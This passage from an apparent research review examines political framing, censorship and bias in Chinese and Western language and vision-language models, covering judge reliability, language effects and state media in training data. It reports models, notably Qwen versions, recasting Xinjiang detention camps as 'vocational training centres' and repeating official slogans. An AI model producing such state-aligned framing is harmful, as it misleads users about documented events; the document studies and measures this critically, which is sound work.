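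Besides substitution, the rubric includes two forms of framing. Endorsement means repeating official slogans or positions. Deflection here means changing the target, for example by blaming foreign forces, or presenting a documented event as a matter of opinion. Claude found substitution in 75% of the framed answers, endorsement in 52% and deflection in 15%. Many answers combined them. Claude had to support each decision with exact quotations from the answer so that readers could check the decision.

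One example of substitution comes from Qwen2-VL-7B, the oldest Qwen model in the study. Shown a column of tanks beside Tiananmen Square in June 1989, it described a "military parade" with "a sense of grandeur and national pride". This may be an ordinary mistake, since tanks in formation on a wide avenue look like a parade and a small model from 2024 may not have recognised the event. The rubric excludes random errors, but a single answer cannot show whether an error is random. A matched control, such as a photograph of Soviet tanks in Prague in 1968, could. If the model described a parade there too, its answer about Beijing would be weak evidence of Chinese political influence. Yang and colleagues did not pair their photographs with foreign ones.

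Other examples are less ambiguous. Qwen3.5-9B described rows of men in a fenced yard in Xinjiang as people at a "vocational skills education and training centre", and dismissed the term "re-education camp" as a misunderstanding created by outside forces. Misreading the picture would not explain this answer.

A keyword detector designed to find refusals caught 73% of them but only 4.6% of the framed answers. A list of official phrases such as "vocational training" would probably catch more of the framing. It would still miss the description "military parade", which is suspicious only to someone who knows what the photograph shows.

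### Framing in Chinese and English

Claude found framing in 10.9% of all answers. The rate was 16.0% for requests in Chinese and 5.9% for those in English.

| Models | Framed, Chinese | Framed, English | Refused, Chinese | Refused, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Two other models | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| All nine | 16.0% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

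The odds of framing were 0.190 (16.0/84.0) in Chinese and about 0.062 (5.9/94.1) in English, an odds ratio of about 3.1. In a regression that also accounted for task type and model origin, the odds ratio was 3.67 (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 4.20). Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese than in English.

The direction of the language effect is the study's firmest result, because it comes from comparing each model with itself. All nine models gave politically framed answers more often in Chinese than in English. If language made no difference, all nine would shift in the same direction in only about one in 256 studies. The size of the effect is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which judged all 21,708 answers separately, labeled 17.6% of the Chinese answers and 8.7% of the English ones as framed, an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.2.

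Language also affected the French and American models. Their developers did not have to pass a Chinese regulator's tests, so Chinese-language training text is a more likely cause for those models. For the Chinese models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of training text from that of post-training, which may also work differently in each language.

Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered much more than the language of the question. In this study, the two gaps were similar, at 10.1 percentage points for language and 8.9 for origin. The findings may differ partly because Pan and Xu measured refusals, and language affected framing much more than refusal in this study.

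### How much framing did the judge miss?

Three experts, all native Chinese speakers, scored a sample of 200 answers. Yang and colleagues measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, an alternative to Cohen's kappa that is more stable when nearly all the answers fall into one category. For example, the experts agreed 99% of the time on the language score, but the average kappa was below 0.2. AC1 was 0.97 for refusal, 0.62 for information integrity and only 0.39 for framing. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* quotes a common scale for kappa that rates values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair". The scale's creators acknowledged that its cut-offs are arbitrary.

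According to the published figures, all three experts saw framing in 21 of the 200 answers, two saw it in another 20, and only one saw it in another 85. The framing rate in the sample is therefore 10.5% if all three must agree, 20.5% if a majority is enough, and 63% if one expert is enough.

The instructions may have added to the confusion by suggesting that the experts ask whether official state media would need to edit the answer. State media would not need to edit a bland description that leaves out everything sensitive, so an expert who applied this test literally would count some omissions as framing.

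Yang and colleagues treated the majority's decision as correct, which made 41 of the 200 answers framed. Claude flagged 21 answers, 18 of them correctly. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 18/21, or 0.86, and its recall (the share of framed answers that it found) was 18/41, or 0.44. GPT-5.5 did about as well, with precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.46. Both judges mostly erred by missing framing, whereas two-thirds of the flags from Gemini, Frank's judge, were false alarms, so raw rates from the two studies are not comparable.

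Precision and recall allow a rough correction of the overall rate:

10.9% × 0.86 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 21%

Multiplying by 0.86 removes the false alarms and leaves 9.4%. Dividing by 0.44 then adds the framed answers Claude missed. The correction assumes that the majority was right and that Claude's precision and recall were the same in the full set as in the sample. The result is almost exactly the rate the majority found in the sample, so the correction is best treated as a check that Claude's count and the experts' scores are consistent.

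The result is also imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of such corrections, which produces a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 30% for these counts. Nearly all of that width comes from the small number of answers that people scored, above all the 41 framed ones. Having experts score a few hundred more answers would narrow the interval, while having Claude judge another 20,000 would hardly change it.

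### Comparing Chinese models with the others

Claude flagged framing in 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers and 4.0% of the other models', a ratio of 3.2. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge's misses largely cancel out in such comparisons. This holds if the judge misses the same share in both groups. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 10%. A judge that detects 44% of the framing in each group gives rates of 13.2% and 4.4%, and the ratio is still 3. But if it detects half of the framing in the first group and a quarter in the second, it gives 15% and 2.5%, and the ratio doubles to 6.

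An odds ratio behaves in nearly the same way as long as framing is uncommon. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated tests with no false positives. The odds ratio was almost unchanged when a test missed equal shares of cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but it was biased when the shares differed.

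In Yang and colleagues' sample, Claude missed 17 of the 35 framed answers from Chinese models and all six from the other two, so its ratio of 3.2 is probably too high. GPT-5.5 missed 19 of the 35 and three of the six. Both GPT-5.5 and the majority of the experts put the ratio at 1.6, so Yang and colleagues report a range of 1.6 to 3.2.

The natural remedy is to correct each group separately, but six framed answers are too few for that, and the correction would require dividing by a recall of zero. Using one correction for both groups can make the estimates worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test on biology questions in which the judge was much better at grading one model than the other. A shared correction then made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate.

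False alarms also matter when framing is rare. Claude wrongly flagged 3 of the 159 unframed answers in the sample, or 1.9%. In the full set, it flagged only 1.6% of English answers from Llama and Pixtral, so many of those flags could be mistakes. False alarms have the opposite effect, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

The choice of models limits the comparison more than the judge does. There are 36 ways to pick two models out of nine, so even if the two non-Chinese models have the lowest rates, chance would produce that result one time in 36 (p = 0.028). After Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the p-value rose to 0.11, which is not significant.

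Llama 3.2 and Pixtral both date from September 2024. Qwen2-VL-7B came out a month earlier, and Claude found framing in 4.8% of its answers, close to the other two models' average of 4.0%. The two newest Qwen models produced about 60% of all the framed answers from Chinese models, and the other five averaged about 7%. The study included no newer American or European model, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models' origin and how much from their age.

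### Sensitive and less sensitive photographs

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the gap between Chinese and other models was larger on sensitive subjects, to check whether general causes could explain it. Pan and Xu made the same check with their 30 less sensitive questions.

| Models | Framed, sensitive subjects | Framed, less sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18.38% | 3.54% |
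| Other | 5.92% | 0.37% |
| Gap | 12.46 points | 3.17 points |

The test subtracts the second gap from the first:

(18.38 − 5.92) − (3.54 − 0.37) = 12.46 − 3.17 ≈ 9.3 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 17.8 points. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant.

But the two columns contain different kinds of task. The number of answers in each group shows that the sensitive column includes all the questions that named a subject in words, which drew far more framing than photographs did. The less sensitive column has only descriptions of photographs. A fairer comparison, based on the published rates, uses only the 200 core photographs. On the 155 sensitive ones, about 12.6% of the Chinese models' answers and 3.4% of the others' were framed. In this comparison, the difference shrinks from 9.3 points to about 6.

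The result also depends on the test subtracting percentages instead of dividing them. A less sensitive photograph, such as a portrait of an official, gives a model little to distort, so framing is less common. If Chinese models were three times as likely as the others to frame any subject, the gap in percentage points would still be much larger on sensitive photographs. In relative terms, the published gap is larger on less sensitive subjects, where Chinese models framed nearly ten times as many answers as the others, compared with about three times as many on sensitive ones. That higher ratio depends on just two framed answers from Llama and Pixtral, so it doesn't prove that the relative gap is larger on less sensitive subjects in general.

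The less sensitive photographs also cover a narrower range of topics. Thirty-four of the 45 show Hong Kong, Taiwan, or Party leaders and symbols, and none concerns Xinjiang, Tibet or the democracy movements. The test therefore supports the modest conclusion that framing is concentrated on sensitive subjects, but it is weaker evidence that regulation caused the difference between Chinese and other models.

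### Naming a subject and showing it

When a question named one of the 52 subjects, 36.5% of answers were framed and 25.0% were refusals. When models were given a photograph of the same subject, 9.8% of answers were framed and 1.4% were refusals. Yang and colleagues suggest that framing comes mainly from what the models learned from text, and that the image itself does little to trigger it.

The requests also differed in wording, however. "Please tell me about the 2019 Hong Kong anti-extradition law protests" asks for an account of a political event, while "Describe the content of this photograph" can be answered with a list of people, buildings and banners. In an additional experiment, Yang and colleagues asked "What is happening in this image?" about the 200 core photographs. Framing rose from 8.8% to 11.4% in Claude's scoring and from 11.5% to 16.9% in GPT-5.5's, although the answers were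 shorter on average. The wording of the request therefore probably explains part of the gap between named and pictured subjects.

Another part may come from models failing to recognise what a photograph shows. A model that fails to recognise Liu Xiaobo has no cue to repeat the official account of him. The visual grounding score does not settle this, because a model can correctly describe a man in glasses without identifying him. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) found that vision-language models in general struggle to recall facts about a subject presented only in a picture. Low framing rates on photographs could reflect this general weakness, which also affects recall of harmless facts.

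Of the 756 answers about images altered to silhouettes, 18 were framed. Nine of these concerned a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike, five a picture of mass Covid testing, three the student leader Chai Ling and one Xi Jinping. The seven harmless silhouettes, which included a cat, a queue and a marathon crowd, led to no framed answers. A model can apparently produce official rhetoric from a shape alone if the shape is familiar enough, though half of the framed answers concerned one photograph.

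Yang and colleagues also report that altering images reduced framing sharply compared with the core photographs (odds ratio 0.23). That comparison is misleading because half of the 14 images they altered were harmless controls. Only 3.4% of answers about the unaltered versions were framed, and the rate fell only to 2.4% for the silhouettes, with no steady trend in between.

A better design would first establish what each model recognises. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) does this for ordinary factual questions. It checks that a model can identify the subject of an image, then asks a question about that subject. If the model answers incorrectly, the paper repeats the question with the same image and adds the subject's name. A correct answer then means the model knew the fact but could not recall it from the image alone. An auditor could apply the same steps to framing by keeping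 only the photographs whose subjects a model can identify, then making the same request with and without the name. Any remaining difference in framing would come from the name itself.

### Why most answers failed the test of facts

On information integrity, 84.7% of all answers failed. Most of these failures have no political explanation. The expected facts often include the name, date and background of an event, which a photograph does not show and the request did not ask for. For example, an answer that describes men sitting in rows behind a fence does what the request asked, but it fails if it does not mention Xinjiang.

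The American and French models failed more often than the Chinese ones, at 86.5% versus 82.8% in English and 92.0% versus 84.0% in Chinese. An auditor who treated every missing fact as censorship would have concluded that Llama and Pixtral were more heavily censored. The results also depended on how strict the standard was. The human experts, whose instructions let them excuse minor omissions, passed about 30% of the answers in their sample, roughly twice the share that Claude passed in the full set.

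The type of failure is more informative than the overall rate. Of the framed answers that failed, 57.0% failed because they contained a false or substituted statement. Of the unframed answers that failed, 12.9% failed for that reason, and 53.9% left out both the subject and its context. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since calling a detention site a training centre counts as both a substitution and a factual error.

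An omission score needs a baseline from less sensitive subjects because models leave out expected facts there too. Yang and colleagues counted answers that described the picture correctly, without refusing or framing, but left out expected facts. According to Claude, the Chinese models gave such answers for 55.3% of sensitive images and 43.7% of less sensitive ones, a difference of 11.6 points. For the other models, the difference was only 0.6 points (41.3% against 40.7%).

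This may be a sign of political omission, which the overall failure rate would not have shown. But GPT-5.5 also found a difference for the non-Chinese models, of 7.7 points compared with 12.3 for the Chinese ones. The events in sensitive photographs may also be harder to recognise than a party congress or a city skyline. A missing fact would be much easier to interpret if the requests asked directly what happened, when and to whom.

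### From refusal to framing in four Qwen models

The four Qwen models are the study's evidence that censorship has changed form. The table shows the lengths of answers that were not refusals, after the researchers removed formatting and closing summaries.

| Model | Framed | Refused | Median length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
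| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

Framing increased with each model generation, and GPT-5.5's scoring put the generations in the same order. The framing also became more open, with endorsement appearing in 47% of the oldest model's framed answers and 75% of the newest model's. Frank reported a similar shift away from refusal in Qwen's text models, though based on far fewer questions.

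The change only partly fits Yang and colleagues' description of it as a migration from refusal to framing. Refusals fell by 4.4 points while framing rose by 28.2, so even if the entire drop in refusals had turned into framed answers, it would account for less than a sixth of the increase. Most of the new framing must have replaced answers that were previously neither refused nor framed.

Better image recognition could explain much of this rise in framing. A model that identifies only men in a yard will write a neutral description, while one that recognises a Xinjiang detention camp can repeat the government's account of it. Yang and colleagues argue that framing rose as the models became more capable, so limited ability is a poor explanation for it. But if recognition triggers framing, as their silhouette results suggest, a more capable model would frame more answers even if its developer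 had not changed its politics. Measuring framing only on photographs that all four models can identify would test this.

The newer models' descriptions are about four times as long as the oldest model's, so they have more room for a sentence that a judge would flag. But length alone does not determine the rate of framing, because answers to "What is happening in this image?" were shorter than plain descriptions and more often framed.

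The models also differ in size, and Qwen3.5-9B has a different internal design from the other three. With only four generations, even a perfectly steady rise has a p-value of 0.083, because four items have only 24 possible orderings.

Alibaba has since released newer models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that in October the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's answers to political questions in Chinese. Interpretic AI also distributes a version of the model with the censorship removed, so it has an interest in the result. No outside group had repeated the test by 1 November. The test used only text questions, so it does not show whether framing in descriptions of photographs has continued to rise.

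## Comparing American and Chinese models on each other's political issues

Most of the tests so far covered subjects that are sensitive in China. An American model could do well on them and still favour the US government's account of its foreign policy. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) therefore had two American and two Chinese models write about issues concerning both countries, in English and in Chinese.

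### Building 36,000 writing requests

Lim and Röttger drew their issues from 13,374 news articles. Coverage of China came from seven American outlets, and coverage of the United States came from a Chinese news portal. Software grouped the articles by topic, and the researchers chose 30 issues about each country. The China issues include the treatment of Uyghurs, Covid-19 and the 2024 economic stimulus. The US issues include gun violence, the Gaza war and the plan to annex Greenland.

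Each country's issues are the ones the other country's press writes about, and the wording of some, such as "Chinese cyber-espionage", implies wrongdoing. When a model writes a critical text about such an issue, it is partly responding to the wording of the request. This matters less when comparing two models on the same issue.

Lim and Röttger turned the issues into requests using 100 templates from *IssueBench* (2025), an earlier dataset by Röttger and other colleagues, who had extracted them from real conversations with chatbots. One template asks for a letter to the user's boss about the issue, another for the plot of a novel and another for the outline of a report. With 60 issues, three framings of each issue and two languages, this makes 100 × 60 × 3 × 2 = 36,000 requests per model. The published results appear to cover 12,000 texts per model, which would correspond to one of the three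 framings.

Writing tasks have two advantages over multiple-choice opinion tests. First, models' answers to such tests are unstable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a popular political quiz and found that their answers changed with the wording of the questions, with the instructions that forced a choice, and when the models no longer had to pick an option. Second, a request for a report outline does not ask for an opinion, so any stance in the text comes from the model. A model that picks "neutral" in a quiz might still fill an outline with points for one side.

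### What the models wrote

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each text from 1 (only favourable to the issue) to 5 (only critical), with 3 for a neutral or balanced text and a separate label for refusals. People also labelled 500 of the texts and agreed well with each other. Measured against their labels, Gemini's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81.

The score covers stance only. A text could earn a 3 while omitting the central fact or using the government's term for it.

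The table shows the percentage of favourable texts (scores 1 and 2) minus the percentage of critical ones (4 and 5), calculated from the published distributions.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
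| Qwen3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about the China issues in Chinese, by 17 to 43 points. On the US issues, switching to Chinese moved the two groups apart, making the American models more favourable and the Chinese models more critical. Lim and Röttger conclude that requests in Chinese favour China and disfavour the United States, but on average the American models do not show the second effect. This may be partly because some "US issues" are really about China, such as panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea.

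The gap between American and Chinese models was also much larger in Chinese than in English. On China issues it was about 9 points in English and 24 in Chinese, and on US issues it was 13 and 28. An audit in English alone would have missed more than half of the gap seen in Chinese. But there were only two models from each country, so the two Chinese models would be the two most critical of the United States one time in six by chance.

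The models rarely refused requests, and their refusal rates barely reflected these differences. On the treatment of Uyghurs, where the two groups' stances differed most, the Chinese models refused 3% of requests and the American models 1%.

### Language and origin, issue by issue

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts have the same mix of scores and rises as the mixes diverge. They measured it between languages for models of the same origin, and between origins for texts in the same language. The average divergence was larger between languages (0.066) than between origins (0.056; p = 0.04), but this difference was small compared with the variation between issues.

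| Issue | Effect of origin | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
| China's approach to Covid-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.088 | 0.224 |
| China's push for technological self-reliance | 0.010 | 0.211 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.099 | 0.091 |
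| US approach to pandemics | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |

In averages of the published figures for individual issues, language mattered more than a model's origin on the China issues (about 0.11 against 0.08). On Xi's approach to governance, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Origin mattered more on the US issues (0.06 against 0.04). The US issues on which it clearly mattered more were about governance and foreign policy, including the economy, natural disasters and the response to Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

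Lim and Röttger also state that language effects were strongest on China issues involving sovereignty and human rights. Their figures for Tibet and the Uyghurs contradict this, because these two issues had the largest origin effects of all 60, more than twice the size of the language effects on the same issues. More accurately, a model's origin had more effect than language on the subjects most sensitive to Beijing, while language had more effect on broader questions about how well China is governed.

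As with Pan and Xu's questions, some of the language effect may come from translation. "Foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation in English, but the literal Chinese translation has less of that association. The Chinese for Xi's "approach to governance" is an elevated phrase, closer to "the way of governing a country". Both issues are among the three with the largest language effects.

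### Putting each claim both ways

Opinion tests are also weakened by models' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. If a model agrees that China's territorial claims are lawful, it may have a pro-China slant or may just agree with most things. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by presenting every claim in two opposite versions.

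For example, one version of their Taiwan claim holds that a formal American promise to defend the island would do more to keep the Taiwan Strait stable than to destabilise it. The reversed version holds that the promise would do more to destabilise it. The model chooses from four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers convert each choice to a score from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), so agreement counts as +1 for the first version and −1 for the second. Here is how three invented models would score:

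| Model | Promise brings stability | Promise brings instability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | Agree (+1) | Agree (−1) | 0 |
| Holds the pro-US view | Agree (+1) | Disagree (+1) | +1 |
| Holds the pro-China view | Disagree (−1) | Strongly agree (−2) | −1.5 |

An auditor who used only the first version could not tell the first two models apart. Averaging the results from both versions separates them because any tendency to agree cancels out.

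Guey and colleagues tested seven claims on five Chinese models, five American models and a French model from Mistral. They gave each model both versions of every claim 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, collecting 19,712 answers in total. Mistral's model agreed with statements more often than any other, but its average score was close to neutral, at +0.05. Alibaba's Qwen averaged −0.73, a significant lean toward China.

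Guey and colleagues also measured the habit of agreeing as "swing", half the difference between a model's scores on the two versions. They report a swing of 0.22 for both Mistral and Qwen, and conclude that the two are equally agreeable but only Qwen is biased. But swing probably misses most of the habit. Agreeing with the first version is pro-US for four of the claims and pro-China for the other three, so averaging across claims cancels much of the habit before the two versions are compared. A model that agreed equally with everything, at Mistral's average strength of 1.22, would have a swing of only about 0.17 (1.22 ÷ 7). The equal swings therefore don't show that Qwen and Mistral are equally agreeable, but this problem doesn't affect the averages that measure their political lean.

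Guey and colleagues acknowledge that two-way wording also cannot remove a model's tendency to agree only with claims that flatter one side. And a score toward China on their scale does not always indicate bias. GPT-5.3 scored −1.25 on American tariffs, further toward China than DeepSeek at −0.68, because its answers rated the tariffs as disrupting trade more than they protect economic security, a view many American economists would share.

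### Mandarin and Portuguese

All 11 models leaned further toward China in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.06) on a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2. On the claim that American sanctions over Xinjiang have more to do with human rights than with meddling in China's affairs, Qwen's score moved from 0.01 in English to −1.98 in Mandarin. The score for Grok, from the American company xAI, moved from +0.63 to −1.65.

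Models might answer differently in any language other than English, perhaps because they are less capable in other languages. To check this, Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese, which is neither country's main language. The average shift toward China was 0.12, about a seventh of the shift in Mandarin, and it appeared in eight of the 11 models.

The Portuguese control therefore rules out the switch away from English as the cause of most of the Mandarin shift, but it does not show which feature of Mandarin is responsible. Portuguese is much closer to English than Mandarin is, so a more distant language, such as Turkish, would be a stricter control. The most likely cause is the Chinese text in the training data, but this experiment did not examine any training data.

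Language also affects answers about wars that China is not fighting in. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three American models to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so a general tendency to agree cancels out. It can run from −100 to +100, and negative scores favour Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but how strongly varied, with scores of −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

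Countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian answers also tended to give Ukraine less support at the United Nations. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data may explain the pattern. For languages with little text, such as Sango, the model's poor grasp of the language could also be a cause, because a model that processes the statements poorly would rate both sides nearer the middle, but this does not explain the results for Russian or Mandarin.

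Origin and language had almost equal effects in the study by Guey and colleagues. The Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12, a gap of 0.87, and every Chinese model leaned further toward China than every American one. The gap was only 0.14 on alternatives to the dollar, where both groups took the pro-China side, but 1.50 on Taiwan. Based on the published scores, language shifted the results on Taiwan by an average of only about 0.2, so origin mattered far more than language on that subject.

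### Taiwan's sovereignty in two languages

The test of 17 models in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* had a similar result. It used ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?", each put once in English and once in Chinese. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid phrases such as "province of China". Here are the scores of eight of the models:

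| Model | Passed in Chinese, out of 10 | Passed in English, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

The ten American models passed an average of 8.1 questions in Chinese and 8.8 in English, while the six Chinese models averaged 2.5 and 1.7. The gap between the two groups was 5.6 questions in Chinese and 7.1 in English. Changing the language moved each group's average by less than one question.

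The paper, by a member of Taiwan's legislature, argues that Chinese models do worse in English because their developers deliberately trained them to spread propaganda abroad. The scores are weak evidence for this. Only three of the six models did worse in English, two of them by a single question. DeepSeek Chat's drop from five to one is significant by the paper's approximate test (p = 0.046), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125. The Chinese questions were also written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text or respond as if to a Taiwanese user. Simplified characters, used in mainland China, might have reversed the pattern.

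The pass standard is also a political position. An answer that only describes Taiwan's status as disputed could fail, although many governments avoid recognising Taiwan as a state. This may be why Mistral and Grok failed so many questions, and it means a low score alone does not show Beijing's influence.

### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim about origin in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation, presented as someone else's, and asked it to rate how positive the writer seemed about the person. They also tagged each figure with the causes he or she supported or opposed, to see which causes a model favoured.

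American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the two groups differed in both language and origin, and work by Guey and colleagues suggests that each could account for about half of the gap. Buyl and colleagues examined the two separately and found differences by language and by region. Every model also rated its own text, so some of the differences may come from how models rate a description rather than from what they wrote.

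Models from the same country also differed widely. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than Grok did. Baidu's model was closer to China and Russia than Alibaba's, which was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe. The "creators" could therefore be companies as much as countries. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, so their results do not show that any developer intended its model's views.

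Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested the claim on Swiss politics using Smartvote, an online questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler built a map of Swiss political opinion from 184 members of parliament's answers to 67 Smartvote questions, then placed 66 models from five countries on it. The Chinese and Western models all fell in one narrow area left of centre. A model's country of origin did not predict its position (p = 0.872).

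Barmettler then gave eight leading models 48 real Swiss referendum proposals. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the referendums they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position in one test did not predict its position in the other, so a political leaning measured with one kind of question may not carry over to another. The questionnaire had four answer options and included arguments for and against, while the main referendum test allowed only yes or no and gave a short summary. It is hard to say which difference caused the change.

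These results count against the idea that Chinese models have a distinct general ideology. They do not contradict the findings on China, because the questionnaire covered issues such as the Swiss minimum wage, on which Beijing has no official position. It was also only in German, so it could not detect a difference that appears mainly in Chinese.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training. They described disputes between pairs of countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. In English, post-training moved the three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models toward it. But only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly favouring China, at odds of about 18 to 1. The other three Chinese models ended up close to neutral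 or slightly against China, so a model from a Chinese developer does not necessarily favour China.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable difference between American and Chinese models in which country they favoured. The study gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, varying the nationalities of the user and the target. Models from both countries refused requests to weaken a target less often when the target was from the United States or an allied country than when it was from China or one of its allies. The requests were in English and asked for practical help, and the study counted refusals, so it could have missed differences in how the models describe political events.

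The claim that models reflect their creators' views therefore holds only in a narrow form. Chinese models tend to be closer to Beijing's position than American models are on subjects the Chinese government treats as internal matters, above all Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. The difference varies greatly between companies and is often larger in Chinese. American models are less uniform. In the study by Guey and colleagues, their average scores fell on both sides of neutral, and some sided with China in Mandarin on questions where they had sided with the United States in English.

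## Tracing slanted answers to state media in training data

Guey and colleagues found that all 11 models leaned further toward China in Mandarin, but they did not examine the models' training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced state-written text from the web into models' answers in six studies. Only one of the six changed what a model learned and measured the effect. The others looked for signs of the same process in public training data and commercial models.

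### State text in an open training collection

AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, an open collection drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX with two sets of what they call state-coordinated media. One was about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

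To find copied text, they split every document into overlapping runs of five consecutive words and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of documents, counting a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Suppose two texts each contain 100 different five-word runs and share 20. Their similarity is 20 ÷ (√100 × √100) = 0.2, which just meets the threshold. A single shared passage of 24 words would produce this score, because it contains 20 five-word runs. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

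About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at close to the average rate. With the same method, only 0.13% of the collection matched Chinese Wikipedia, so state text was about 12 times as common. The paper also gives a ratio of 41, but that compares state text copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site.

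A page can match even if the state did not write it. Most matched pages shared only some passages with a state article, and only about 12% came from a known government or news site. Much of the overlap is standard political phrasing that has spread across Chinese websites. An article that criticised an official speech while quoting it at length could also match. However, the 1.64% probably understates the state's influence on the collection, because the two sets contain only part of what the state writes and matching cannot detect text that censors removed.

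State media are also easier to include in training data because they are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and try to keep AI companies out. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the same imbalance in chatbots' live web searches, which often lead users to state media.

### Testing what commercial models remember

The presence of state text in CulturaX does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it. Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by testing whether the companies' models could complete typical state phrases from memory:

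1. A statistical method picks the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages, and the 1,000 that best distinguish the other pages.
2. A model receives the first ten words of each phrase and continues it, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness.
3. A program counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real ending. It divides this number by the length of the longer text.
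4. A result below 0.4 counts as memorised. Refusals are left out.

A 20-character ending would still count as memorised if seven characters were wrong (7 ÷ 20 = 0.35). When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.2, the memorisation rates fell by about half.

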